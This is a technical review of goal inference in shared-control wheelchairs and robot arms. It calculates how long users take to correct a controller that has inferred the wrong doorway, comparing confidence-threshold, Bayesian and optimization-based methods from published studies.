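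People can learn to deal with assistance like this. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had participants pick up a cup while the assistance drove the robot away from their goal. The participants could overcome this by correcting for the way the robot now moved. But such corrections make it harder to infer what a user wants. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) point out that users change their behaviour when they get assistance, while some methods assume they don't. If someone in a wheelchair habitually steers right to cancel a pull to the left, the software may infer that they want something on the right.

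Experiments that impose a wrong destination on wheelchair users are hard to find. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control of a mobile robot, describes a conflict much like the two-door example, in which the software predicts one goal while the user steers towards another. It warns that relying heavily on the software filters out noise from the user's input but may also suppress a genuine change of mind.

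### Noticing that the robot is wrong

Recent studies of robot arms have looked more closely at how users notice a wrong inference. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 people steered a dot on a screen towards one of two targets that were close together. Each trial paused halfway, and participants had to say which target the software had inferred. With ordinary assistance, which took the direct route, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the software exaggerated its movement to make the target obvious, they were right in 96% or 99% of trials, depending on how strongly it exaggerated.

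Liu and colleagues then tested the exaggerated movement with 15 people and a real robot arm. Joystick effort fell by 27%, and the task took 12% longer. The software was generally meant to help with the right object in these trials, so the drop in effort doesn't measure how quickly people corrected it when it chose the wrong object.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?*, a 2026 study of another robot arm, found that showing users the goal the software had inferred reduced the number of times that inference switched during a trial. The study counts these switches as corrective inputs. Fewer switches may well mean fewer conflicts, but a user who pushes for ten seconds without changing the inference would be counted as making no correction.

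The moment someone intervenes is informative too. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied people who took hold of a robot's gripper and guided it to the right place. Knowing when they stepped in, and where and in which direction they first moved the gripper, helped the software infer their goal early in the correction. Earlier work by the group found that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. A wheelchair could use timing similarly, for instance by giving more weight to a joystick push that comes just after it starts to turn. However, it is harder to tell whether a joystick push is deliberate than whether a hand on a gripper is.

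Making the chair's inference more obvious also has a drawback. Liu and colleagues caution that when the software is confident and wrong, exaggerated, forceful assistance could be harder for the user to ignore, though they did not test this case. In the two-door example, an early swing to the left would reveal the mistake sooner but leave the user with a larger turn to undo.

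## A confidence threshold on a wheelchair: Carlson and Demiris's controller

At Imperial College London, Tom Carlson and Yiannis Demiris built a wheelchair that infers which doorway the driver is heading for and helps them through. The students in the arm experiment could lower the machine's confidence by moving separately from it, but the wheelchair's driver cannot, because its confidence depends on where the chair is. *Human-Wheelchair Collaboration Through Prediction of Intention and Adaptive Assistance* described the first version in 2008, and *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair* described a revised one in 2012. Both papers give the confidence formula, so readers can calculate how far the chair must turn before the controller drops a wrong prediction.

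The software starts from a list of targets that someone has entered by hand. In the 2012 trials, these were three doorways on a map of the office. A camera on the chair reads markers on the ceiling and locates the chair to within 5 centimetres and 2 degrees. Ten times a second, the software calculates for each doorway

confidence = exp(−distance) × exp(−(2/π) × heading error).

The distance is in metres. The heading error is the angle, in radians, between the direction the chair faces and the direction of the doorway. Turning 90 degrees away from a door lowers the confidence as much as moving one metre farther from it.

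If no doorway has a confidence above 0.2, the user drives as usual. Otherwise the software picks the doorway with the highest confidence, however small its lead (a winner-takes-all rule). It then plans a short path to that doorway, adding waypoints until the chair's outline clears every obstacle on the map and the chair approaches the opening straight on. The chair steers towards this path while the user keeps pushing the joystick.

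Carlson and Demiris describe this as inferring intentions from joystick input, but the joystick does not appear in the formula. Pushing the joystick affects the inference only by turning or moving the chair. The same is true of the general method Demiris and Carlson set out in 2009 in *Lifelong robot-assisted mobility*. The software runs a model of each possible action, compares the models' predictions with what happens next, and takes the closest match as the user's intention.

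The formula also does not use the chair's past movements, unlike methods that accumulate evidence. Once the chair points elsewhere, its earlier approach to the wrong door no longer affects the result.

### How far the chair has to turn

In the two-door example, assistance towards the left door ends when the confidence in it falls to 0.2. This happens when

heading error = (π/2) × (ln 5 − distance),

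which in degrees is 90 × (1.61 − distance). The table assumes that the chair faces the left door at first and then turns on the spot at 90 degrees per second, the top rate in the 2012 trials.

| Distance from the left door | Confidence when facing it | Turn that ends the assistance | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.22 | 10° | 0.1 s |
| 1 m | 0.37 | 55° | 0.6 s |
| 0.5 m | 0.61 | 100° | 1.1 s |

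These values are calculated, and the times are lower limits because they ignore any resistance from the assistance and the time the chair needs to accelerate, which is around two seconds from a standstill to top speed. The angles are also imprecise, because an error of 5 centimetres in the chair's position shifts them by 4.5 degrees.

Early corrections are much easier than late ones. At 1.5 metres a slight turn is enough, but at half a metre the user has to turn the chair past parallel to the wall. At the trials' top speed of one metre per second, a chair would travel from 1.5 metres to about 0.3 metres in the 1.17 seconds that Dicianno's drivers took to respond to a beep.

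### What a push on the joystick does

In the 2008 version, the chair pulled only gently towards the path until it reached the first waypoint. Carlson and Demiris write that large opposing joystick signals let the user deviate during this stage, after which the confidence falls and the user regains full control, but they do not say how large the signals must be. Beyond the first waypoint, the software set the direction and the user controlled only the speed. The path began 60 centimetres before the door, so a user who had not corrected the chair by about that point could only slow down, stop or reverse.

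The 2012 version replaced these stages with a formula:

command = gain × (confidence × path command + (1 − confidence) × user's command).

Each command contains a forward speed and a turn rate. The arbitration weight α equals the confidence. It starts at 0.2 when the assistance begins and rises as the chair approaches its target, whereas the aggressive arm assistance took full control as soon as its confidence passed the threshold.

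The gain is the size of the push, as a fraction of the joystick's maximum, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the stick and the direction of the path command, with a minimum of zero. When the user pushes the stick to full travel, the gain is 1 along the path, 0.87 at 30 degrees from it, 0.5 at 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees or more.

Deviating with the joystick slows the chair but does not directly reduce the software's share of the steering. Suppose the path to the left door runs straight ahead and the user pushes the stick fully to the right. The angle between the stick and the path is 90 degrees, so the gain is zero, and by the published formula the chair neither drives nor turns. Its distance to the door and its heading stay the same, so the controller's confidence in the left door does not change. Holding the stick there, even for a minute, keeps the chair from carrying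 the user through the wrong door, but it does not change the inferred destination.

Pushing the stick fully forward and to the right, at 45 degrees, would turn the chair at about 64 degrees per second in manual driving. Ignoring acceleration, the same push starts turning the assisted chair at only 28 degrees per second when it is one metre from the left door and facing it.

The resistance then grows as the chair turns right, because the path command turns left to bring it back. With the published settings, this command reaches a full left turn when the chair faces about 30 degrees away from its next waypoint. On the joystick, that is at least 45 degrees to the left. The user's stick is 45 degrees to the right, so the gain falls to zero and the chair stops, well short of the 55 degrees that would end the assistance. Easing the stick forward restores some motion, but the chair would then turn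 right at less than 3 degrees per second.

These results are calculated and assume that the next waypoint stays in the direction of the left door. A new path planned from the chair's changed position might begin with a gentler turn. The chair also rolls forward during a diagonal push, and if it passes to one side of the door, the heading error grows faster than the chair turns. The controller may therefore yield to a correction sooner in practice than the formula predicts, but only an experiment could show how much sooner.

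Reversing is a more dependable way out. Carlson and Demiris say the user can back up along the path at any time until the confidence drops below the threshold, though their formula for the gain does not make clear how this works. A chair that starts half a metre away and keeps facing the door has to back up 1.1 metres. This takes about two seconds if the chair accelerates steadily to its top speed over two seconds. The 2008 chair was limited to 15 centimetres per second and would have needed over seven seconds if the limit also applied in reverse.

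After applying the formula, the controller checks for obstacles and looks for a safe direction close to the one the user indicates, up to 45 degrees away. In the two-door example, this check could keep the chair from hitting the wall between the doors, but it doesn't affect which door the software infers.

### When the other door takes over

Assistance towards the left door can also end because the right door's confidence overtakes the left door's. Suppose the centres of the two doors are 1.5 metres apart on the same wall, and the chair is midway between them, 70 centimetres from the wall. Each door is then about a metre away, and the angle between them is 94 degrees.

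If the chair faces the left door, the confidences are 0.36 for the left and 0.13 for the right. After it turns 47 degrees toward the right door, both are 0.21. Any further turn gives the right door the higher confidence, about 5 degrees before the left door's confidence would have dropped below the threshold. The chair therefore switches directly from helping with one door to helping with the other, with no interval of manual control. The winner-takes-all rule requires no minimum lead, so a slight wobble near the halfway direction could switch the inference back and forth.

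A late correction works less well. Suppose the chair is half a metre straight out from the left door and 1.58 metres from the right door. Even when the user turns the chair to face the right door directly, the confidence is 0.27 for the left door and 0.21 for the right. Turning farther lowers both by the same proportion, so turning on the spot can't raise the right door's confidence above the left's. The user has to turn 100 degrees to regain manual control, or move the chair closer to the right door.

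Argall (2016), in *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation*, used a stricter rule on another robotic wheelchair. A door became the active goal only if its confidence exceeded a threshold and was higher than the second-highest confidence by a set margin. The formula again used distance and heading, but beyond one metre it used only heading. With the same distances as above and the chair facing the right door, this formula gives the right door a confidence of 1 and the left door about 0.6, if both doors are detected with certainty.

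In one of Argall's example runs, the chair detected two doors side by side. The user's driving raised the confidence in one door until it became the active goal. The user kept control while giving commands, and the software took over completely only when the commands stopped. A wrong inference is therefore much less serious for someone who can keep pushing the joystick, but riskier for someone who lets go to stop and think, unless the chair is instead set to stop when the joystick is released. The paper demonstrates the method with example runs and gives no correction times.

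### Moving the threshold

Carlson and Demiris chose 0.2 by experiment, as the best compromise between detecting the doors that drivers wanted and falsely detecting others. At a threshold of 0, the chair would always be drawn to the likeliest door, and at 1 it would never help. The formula shows what lies between:

| Threshold | Assistance begins, if the chair faces the door | Turn that ends it at 1 m | Turn that ends it at 0.5 m |
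|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 m away | 117° | 162° |
| 0.2 | 1.6 m away | 55° | 100° |
| 0.3 | 1.2 m away | 18° | 63° |
| 0.5 | 0.7 m away | no assistance yet | 17° |

A higher threshold makes a wrong inference easier to escape, but it also delays the assistance. At a threshold of 0.5, the chair would start helping only 70 centimetres from the door, which leaves little room to line up with a narrow opening.

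A low threshold causes trouble even for users who don't want to go through a door. Suppose someone drives past an open doorway, half a metre from the wall. By the formula, the confidence in that doorway is above 0.2 from nearly 1.3 metres before it until the chair is just past it, and peaks just under 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the chair would try to turn in. A threshold of 0.3 would prevent this, but a driver who did want the doorway would get help about 40 centimetres later.

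The same confidence threshold starts and ends the assistance. A designer could use separate conditions, for instance by requiring high confidence to start helping and ending the help as soon as the user pushes steadily against it. The second condition would need the joystick signal that the confidence formula leaves out.

### What the trials measured

Seventeen people without disabilities tested the 2008 version by driving through one doorway with and without assistance. They took about twice as long with assistance, but most kept closer to the safe path. Measuring closeness to that path favours the assistance, because the software had planned the path and was steering towards it.

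The 2012 evaluation was more thorough. Twenty-one people without disabilities drove a circuit through three doorways, the narrowest with 10 centimetres of total clearance. To add workload, Carlson and Demiris gave them a reaction game in which they used their left hand to press the button matching whichever part of a screen lit up.

Without assistance, 76% of the participants had at least one collision. With assistance, there was one collision in total, which Carlson and Demiris traced to a broken wheel bearing. An earlier paper, *Increasing robotic wheelchair safety with collaborative control* (2010), similarly reported that most unassisted participants crashed when a second task distracted them. Unassisted runs took 32.6 seconds on average, and assisted runs took 3.7 seconds longer.

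Participants also had more attention to spare. Their reaction times in the game fell from 706 to 521 milliseconds at doorways, and their wrong answers fell from 9.2% to 6.6%. The joystick signals became smoother, with 23% less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Eye tracking showed that people looked around less when they had assistance. The spread of their gaze shrank by 15.8% horizontally and 18.0% vertically. By contrast, *Using Visual Attention to Evaluate Collaborative Control Architectures for Human Robot Interaction* had earlier found more eye movement, in a more chaotic pattern, with assistance on. Carlson and Demiris suggest that drivers became more comfortable once the chair also had obstacle avoidance. That is good when the chair has chosen the right destination, but a driver who looks around less may also take longer to notice that it is heading for the wrong door.

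The one wheelchair user in the study had complex regional pain syndrome and arthritis, and used a powered chair for shopping and longer trips. Without assistance she had two minor crashes, while the assisted chair prevented similar ones. With assistance, her reaction times away from doorways fell from 1,032 to 541 milliseconds, and the jerk in her joystick signals fell by 34%. She liked being able to get close enough to a water cooler to get a drink, but felt that the chair sometimes overcompensated when it predicted a collision. Her results are encouraging, but one person who can handle a joystick fairly precisely cannot represent users with weak hands or frequent spasms.

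None of these trials measured how long it took to correct a wrong inference, and wrong inferences were unlikely on the 2012 circuit. The software had data on three doorways, and the drivers went through all three in a fixed order, so they rarely had reason to reject the doorway the chair selected.

In a later experiment with a simulated robot, Carlson, Leeb and colleagues varied the assistance according to how the user was driving (*Online Modulation of the Level of Assistance in Shared Control Systems*). It increased when the user gave more commands per metre, when the software blocked more of those commands, or when the robot stood still for more of the time. Eighteen people steered with two keys while the robot drove forward by itself. They finished in a median of 464 seconds and needed 492 commands, compared with 537 seconds and 615 commands with a system that only prevented collisions.

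Those signs of difficulty could also come from a user resisting a wrong inference. In the two-door example, someone trying to steer away from the left door would push repeatedly, and the chair might stop. If the chair treated this as a need for more help, it would pull harder towards the left door. The extra assistance would also fade slowly, with half remaining after about seven seconds at the published settings. The simulated robot avoided this problem because its assistance steered around obstacles rather than towards an inferred destination.

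## Goal inference with memory: how past evidence delays a correction

Memory, which Carlson and Demiris's controller lacks, makes goal inference steadier. The software starts each update from its previous estimate and adjusts it a little, so one odd movement no longer determines the inferred goal. But when a user has to correct a mistake, their new input must outweigh the earlier evidence.

Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built such a method for a robot arm. The software holds a belief in each goal, a probability between 0 and 1, and updates it in two steps. With two doors, the first step is

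carried-over belief in left = (1 − Δ) × old belief in left + Δ × old belief in right,

where Δ is the assumed chance that the user has changed goal since the last update. The second step multiplies each door's carried-over belief by how likely the latest observation would be if the user wanted that door, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The software infers the user's goal from two observations, the distance to each goal and the joystick command. It gives more belief to nearer goals. To interpret the joystick, Jain and Argall model the user as noisily goal-directed, meaning that people mostly push towards their goal but sometimes push elsewhere. The software compares each push with the command it would give to reach a goal, and the larger the angle between the two, the less likely the push is under that goal. A parameter, β, sets how sharply the likelihood falls as the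 angle grows. When β is low, the software treats the user's aim as unreliable.

### Three seconds of wrong evidence

The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the belief in the left door to the belief in the right one. Zero means both doors are equally likely, and positive values favour the left door. Each observation then adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

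Suppose the software updates ten times a second, and each update shifts the log-odds by 0.2 in the direction the user is pushing. The user steers left around an obstacle for three seconds, then pushes right towards the door they want. If Δ is zero, the log-odds reach 6 after the first 30 updates, which is a 99.8% belief in the left door. Getting back to an even guess takes another 30 updates, so an equally strong correction has to last as long as the wrong evidence did, whether that was three seconds or ten.

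If Δ is 1%, every update also pulls the belief slightly towards an even guess. The pull strengthens as the belief grows, until it cancels the new evidence at a belief of about 96%. After three seconds, the belief is 95%. The correction now takes 12 updates, or 1.2 seconds, and steering left for longer barely changes that. Forgetting also speeds up the correction itself. The first push to the right lowers the log-odds by 0.39 instead of 0.2.

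All these times are calculated, and the 0.2 is an invented value.

### Assistance fades before the inferred goal changes

The user doesn't have to wait for the inferred goal to change, because assistance depends on how certain the inference is. Jain and Argall define confidence as the belief in the likeliest goal minus the belief in the second likeliest. The arbitration weight α is 0 up to a confidence of 0.3 and 0.7 above 0.9. In between,

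α = 0.7 × (confidence − 0.3) / 0.6.

(The published formula leaves out the "− 0.3", which would let α rise above 1. A similar rule in Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, includes the equivalent term.)

With two doors, assistance starts at a belief of 65% and reaches its maximum at 95%. The table applies this rule to the correction above, assuming the chair's own command is a full left turn.

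| What happens after the user starts pushing right | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Full deflection begins to turn the chair right | 2.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Half deflection begins to turn the chair right | 2.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Assistance towards the left door ends | 2.7 s | 0.9 s |
| The two doors are about equally likely | 3.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Assistance towards the right door begins | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |

With forgetting, a user who can push the stick all the way regains the steering in a third of the time the inference takes to change. The user also steers manually for a period between the two kinds of assistance, but Carlson and Demiris's controller can skip this period.

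The delay depends as much on the shape of the rule that sets assistance from belief as on the inference. For two goals, Gopinath and Argall's settings start assistance at a belief of 60% and reach the maximum at 70%. With these settings, in the same example with 1% forgetting, full deflection would turn the chair right only after 0.9 seconds, because α stays at its maximum for most of the correction.

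### What a harder push does

In Jain and Argall's model of the user, only the direction of a push counts as evidence. A user with weak hands who pushes the stick halfway changes the system's belief about the goal as fast as someone who pushes it to its stop. A harder push takes effect sooner only because it has more weight in the blended command.

In other models, a harder push counts as stronger evidence. If the software assumes that commands follow a bell curve around an ideal command, the evidence in the two-door example is proportional to deflection, so half deflection adds 0.1 per update instead of 0.2. After three seconds of wrong evidence from full deflection, a half-deflection correction would take six seconds with no forgetting and 2.1 seconds with 1% forgetting. This model suits users whose deliberate pushes are stronger than their accidental ones, but it disadvantages users who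 can't push hard.

Raising β gives more weight to the correcting pushes, but also to the earlier pushes that caused the mistake. Without forgetting, the two effects cancel and the correction still takes three seconds. With 1% forgetting, doubling the evidence per update shortens the correction from 1.2 to 0.8 seconds.

Distance complicates the correction, because it counts again at every update even if nothing moves. Jain and Argall scale it by the middle of its possible range. If distances run from 0 to 1 metre, an object 40 centimetres closer than another gains 0.2 in log-odds per update. Their β was 0.045, so a push straight towards one object and directly away from the other counts for at most 0.14, if the angle is in radians. (They don't state the unit. In degrees, the same push would count for 8.1 and reverse almost any belief at once.)

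If the unit is radians, the joystick alone could never make the farther object more likely than the nearer one in this example. The user could still regain control, because Jain and Argall set Δ to 10%. With that much forgetting, the remaining 0.06 per update keeps the belief in the nearer object at only about 57%, which is too low for any assistance. The arm would therefore follow the user while the inference was still wrong.

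Their software also averages its observations over two seconds to smooth out noisy or corrective signals. When a user reverses a steady push, the average still points toward the old goal for the first second. Adding such an average to the two-door example lengthens the correction from 3.0 to 4.9 seconds without forgetting, and from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds with 1% forgetting.

### The price of forgetting

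Faster forgetting also lets accidental input change the inferred goal more easily. This time, the user wants the left door and has steered towards it for three seconds when a spasm pushes the stick right for 0.3 seconds. There is no averaging, and each update again counts for 0.2.

| Δ | Belief in the left door before the spasm | Belief after it | Time for a genuine correction |
|---|---|---|---|
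| 0 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 3.0 s |
| 1% | 95% | 88% | 1.2 s |
| 10% | 71% | 49% | 0.3 s |

At 10%, the spasm changes the inferred door. The chair would also help very little, since a belief of 71% gives an α of only about 0.15. At 1%, the spasm lowers α from 0.70 to 0.54, and the chair keeps aiming for the left door.

These figures don't describe Jain and Argall's arm, where each update may have carried more evidence and the two-second average would have reduced the spasm's effect. Δ is also hard to interpret without the update rate. A 1% chance of a goal change per update implies a new goal every ten seconds on average at ten updates a second, but every two seconds at fifty.

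Forgetting also determines how long assistance continues after the user lets go. With a Δ of 1% and no other evidence, assistance towards the left door would take 5.5 seconds to end. If the chair also uses distance to infer the goal, assistance might never end through forgetting alone, because staying beside the left door keeps adding evidence for it.

### People who changed their goal

Jain and Argall ran two studies with a real robot arm and 12 people aged 19 to 35, none of whom had a disability or had operated a robot arm before. In the first, participants watched the arm repeat 30 movements that an expert had recorded with a joystick, and named the object it was heading for or said "not sure". The table held two to four objects, and in eight of the movements the expert switched to another object partway.

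People were less often right about the goal when it changed, but they tended to say they were unsure rather than give a wrong answer. The method that combined distance with joystick input was right more often than they were.

In the second study, participants steered the arm without assistance, using a three-axis joystick. Three tasks involved fetching objects, and a fourth involved pouring and putting things away. Each task also included one trial in which participants changed goal, and a button press recorded when they did. Four inference methods ran at once as participants steered. Two were versions of the Bayesian method, one using only distance and one also using the joystick. The other two came from Dragan and Srinivasa's work, one based on current distance and one on the whole path.

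The whole-path method was generally the first to identify the right goal with enough confidence to assist. The current-distance method was significantly slower than all the others and usually identified the right goal only near the end. But after a change of goal, the whole-path method often assigned high probability to a wrong goal. The Bayesian method with joystick input scored significantly better on those trials by log-loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes most.

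Both Bayesian versions took longer to provide correct assistance in trials where the goal changed, but they recovered early enough to be useful. When participants repeated the tasks with assistance, they were significantly faster with either version than when steering unaided, and fastest with the version that used joystick input.

The button presses could have been used to measure correction time from the moment a person changed goal. Jain and Argall instead report when correct assistance first began in a trial, which may have been before the change. Their results show that forgetting helps after a change of goal, but not how many seconds it saves.

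Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, extended the second study to 24 people without motor impairments and six potential users of assistive robots, most of them with spinal cord injuries. Half of each group used the joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device, again to control a robot arm. Jain fitted β to how each person drove the arm and reports that this worked better than using other people's values. For someone with poor aim, the fitted β would presumably be low. The software would then give less weight to both their accidental pushes and their corrections, while distance would count as much as before.

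### Detecting a changed goal sooner

Gopinath and Argall tested how much memory matters when goals change often. In 500 simulated trials with three to five goals, recursive Bayesian inference identified the right goal 87.43% of the time, and the whole-path method 59.15%. Their own method, adapted from a model of nerve-cell activity, scored 87.46%, practically the same as the Bayesian one. It differs mainly when the user stops giving commands, because it then always returns to rating all goals equally likely.

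They also tried to get better evidence from the user, with software that could switch a robot arm to whichever control mode would best distinguish the possible goals. In a study with eight people, this significantly reduced button presses with a head-operated switch array, but not the time to finish. Similarly, driving straight down the corridor gives almost no evidence about which door the user wants, while a turn gives a lot.

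An experiment in *Robot Trajectron V2* is a closer parallel to the two-door example. A monkey used a brain implant to steer a virtual robot towards a target, which moved when the robot was about halfway there. The assistance combined what it had learned from earlier paths with the monkey's current command. Over 1,786 trials, the monkey reached the new target within ten seconds in 79.7% of unassisted trials but only 67.4% of assisted ones.

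When the target stayed still and an obstacle was in the way, the same assistance raised two monkeys' success rate from 42.0% to 71.5%. When the target moved, the assistance adapted if the monkey responded quickly. If the monkey turned late, the software had already assigned high confidence to the old target and overrode the new command. This is measured evidence that confidence built up earlier can override a correction, but it comes from one animal with a noisy interface, and a success rate doesn't measure how long the successful corrections took.

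People who steered a virtual robot with a keyboard had similar trouble in a few trials. They failed to finish 2.7% of assisted runs, and in some of these the software was overconfident about a wrong goal and trapped the robot beside it. *Robot Trajectron V2* attributes the failures to training the software on paths from a motion planner instead of the users' own driving.

Software could also treat an abrupt change, or jump, in the user's input as a sign of a new goal. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) tested this idea on people operating a robot remotely. The method detected an average of 16.6 jumps in tasks with two goals and 10.5 in tasks with only one. A wheelchair that cleared its memory at every jump would therefore often clear it when the user's goal had not changed.

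*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a method that uses an optimizer to choose commands, continuously adjusting assistance as the inferred intent changes. Its experiment compared this method with two others as 20 people retrieved objects by remote control. The hypotheses were about the whole task, including retrieval time and how much input users gave.

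### When no known goal fits

All these methods divide the belief among the goals on a list. If the user's goal is missing from the list, one of the others can still get a belief close to 1. In the two-door example, the user might want a lift that isn't on the software's map. Their driving might have a likelihood of one in a million if they wanted the left door, and one in a hundred million if they wanted the right one. Neither door explains the driving well, but the left door explains it a hundred times better and gets a belief of 99%. More evidence doesn't help if it keeps favouring the left door over the right.

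Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, address this by asking how well the likeliest goal explains the user's movements on its own, without comparing it with the others. For each goal, the software takes the path so far and adds the best way of finishing it. It then calculates how much worse the result is than the best path from the start. The less worse it is per time step, the higher the estimate of β for that goal. Here β is a measurement of fit, whereas Jain and Argall fixed it in advance. In terms of the robot's share,

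α = 1 − 1/β if β is above 1, and 0 otherwise.

A β of 5 gives the robot 80% of the control, and a β of 2 gives it half. If the most likely goal has a β of 1 or less, the user has full control.

Zurek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that people steered with a keyboard. In one demonstration, an expert steered the arm towards a goal missing from the software's list. The belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, so a rule based on belief would have left the user with no control. The new measure stayed low for every listed goal, so the user kept full control throughout.

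Eleven people, most with a technical background, did three tasks. When the goal was on the list, the new method took less effort than steering unaided and did about as well as a standard blend based on distance. In the other two tasks, reaching an unlisted goal and pouring from a cup, it required significantly fewer key presses than the standard blend and kept significantly closer to the intended path. In these two tasks it did about as well as steering unaided, as one would expect if it had handed over control.

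In the pouring task, the standard blend looked more efficient than the other methods because it moved the arm smoothly to the wrong place and kept users from pouring. Participants could also teach the software a new task with five demonstrations. After that, pouring took less effort than it did without assistance.

A longer list of goals would reduce the need for such a safeguard. *GUIDER* (2026) calculates probabilities for all feasible grasps it finds, and keeps this step separate from the decision about how to assist. A wheelchair could list every opening its sensors detect, but any opening they missed would cause the same problem.

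Zurek and colleagues' method still has a memory because it averages the fit over the whole path. After a long drive towards the left door, the fit for that door falls more slowly when the user turns away. The earlier detour also lowers the fit for the right door once the user heads there. The formula implies that the user would get a period of manual control, and that assistance towards the right door would return only gradually.

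The method is riskier for people whose movements are hard to interpret. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal could appear to be pursuing an unknown one. A wheelchair user with a strong tremor might then lose assistance while trying to steer through a doorway, even though the chair had correctly inferred that goal.

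## Choosing each command by optimization: SmartWheeler and probabilistic shared control

In the schemes described so far, the software first chooses its own command, and a separate rule then sets how much of it to mix with the user's. Optimization-based shared control combines these steps by choosing the command that scores best on several measures, only one of which is closeness to the joystick command. How hard a user must push therefore also depends on how much worse their choice scores on the other measures.

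In *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair*, Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues (2018) built a controller of this kind for SmartWheeler, a commercial powered wheelchair they had fitted with laser scanners, sonar, cameras and a laptop.

### Averaging the cost over both doors

Like the software on Jain and Argall's arm, SmartWheeler assigns a probability to each destination on a list and assumes that the user steers toward a goal with some error. It scores each joystick input against each goal by the remaining distance and turn, and the lower the score, the more the input raises that goal's probability. The software predicts where the chair would go if it obeyed the joystick exactly, so a push to the right counts as evidence for the right-hand door even while the chair is turning left. Carlson and Demiris's controller, by contrast, counted a push only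 if it moved the chair.

Choosing the best command while the user's goal is uncertain is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. An exact solution would have to consider how each movement might change the user's later inputs and what those inputs could reveal about the goal. That takes too long to compute on a moving wheelchair, so Ghorbel and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimization. The software calculates a penalty for each command assuming the user wants the left door, does the same for the right door, and averages the two penalties, weighting each by the estimated probability that the user wants that door.

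As an invented example, suppose turning left carries a penalty of 2 if the user wants the left door and 10 if they want the right one, while driving straight on carries a penalty of 4 either way. If the estimated probability that the user wants the left door is 70%, turning left has an average penalty of 4.4, so the chair drives straight on. At 80%, the average is 3.6 and the chair turns left.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) developed the method for robot arms in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, so that a robot could help before it was sure of the goal. When people used an arm to pick up bites of food, a method that waited for a confident prediction helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. With hindsight optimization, the arm moved towards all the bites at once, and people finished sooner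 with less joystick input.

On a wheelchair, this could make some corrections unnecessary. When the chair is far from the doors, driving forward brings it closer to both, so the software can help without committing to either, but close to the wall no single movement serves both. Javdani and colleagues show the same contrast for the arm, which gets no assistance when it is directly between two goals with equal beliefs, and gets more assistance as one belief grows.

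The approximation also has a side effect that helps users correct the chair. It ignores what the chair could learn from a movement, so the software never opposes the user just to test their reaction.

### Two effects of one push

SmartWheeler's cost for a command also includes the squared difference between that command and the joystick command. This penalty takes effect as soon as the user pushes the joystick, while the belief changes more slowly, as evidence from the joystick accumulates.

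A simplified version shows how the two combine. Let a be the turn that the chair carries out, d the user's deflection to the right, and b the belief in the left door. If the cost for each door is the squared difference between a and a full turn towards it, the total is

cost = b × (a + 1)² + (1 − b) × (a − 1)² + w × (a − d)²,

where w is the weight of the penalty. The cheapest turn is

a = (w × d − (2b − 1)) / (1 + w),

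so the required deflection is (2b − 1) / w. With equal weights (w = 1), it is simply the belief in the left door minus the belief in the right one. A chair that is 90% sure of the wrong door requires a deflection of 0.8, and one that is 60% sure requires 0.2. Doubling w halves both figures. Halving it doubles them, and the 90% case then requires 1.6, which no joystick can deliver.

This still amounts to a linear blend. With w = 1, the chair averages the user's command equally with its own, but the chair's command weakens as the software becomes less certain. At a 90% belief in a left turn, the chair's command is 0.8 of a full left turn, and at 50% it is zero. That makes the mistake easier to outweigh than with a fixed α of 0.5 and a full left turn. At first, though, while the belief is still 90%, even full deflection to the right turns the chair right at only a tenth of the full rate.

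As the user keeps pushing right, the belief shifts toward the right door and starts to help. Suppose each tenth of a second of pushing right lowers the log-odds of the left door by 0.2, as in the earlier example without forgetting. Starting from a 90% belief in the left door, a user who can hold the stick at half deflection begins to turn right after 0.6 seconds, and one who can manage only a quarter deflection does so after 0.9 seconds. After 1.1 seconds the software rates the doors about equally, and after 2.2 seconds it is 90% sure of the right one. By then, half deflection produces 0.65 of a full right turn, more than the user is asking for.

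A weak push can therefore succeed if the user keeps it up, which isn't true of a blend with a fixed weight and a fixed wrong goal. But SmartWheeler's model assumes the user's goal never changes. If three seconds of misleading input had raised the belief to 99.8%, the same half deflection would take 2.5 seconds to turn the chair right. Ghorbel and colleagues calculate the belief from the inputs over "a period of time T" but don't state its length. A shorter period would discard old evidence sooner.

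These figures are calculated, and the actual controller is more complicated. Its goal costs come from a planner that accounts for walls, they change from linear to quadratic with distance, and the penalty covers speed as well as turning. The published formula gives the penalty no separate weight, so its influence depends on the size of the goal costs. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest setting the parameters of these costs to suit the user's needs and driving behaviour. They do not publish the values, so nobody can calculate SmartWheeler's own required deflection from the paper.

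SmartWheeler divides the way to a goal into intermediate targets, which let it allow for different routes around an obstacle. If both doors lead to the same room, they would be targets on the way to one goal. By the published equations, the assistance uses the target with the lowest remaining cost and does not weight targets by the user's apparent preference. Pushing right would not change the system's belief that the room is the goal. The user would have to rely on the penalty, or move the chair until the route through the right-hand door had the lower cost.

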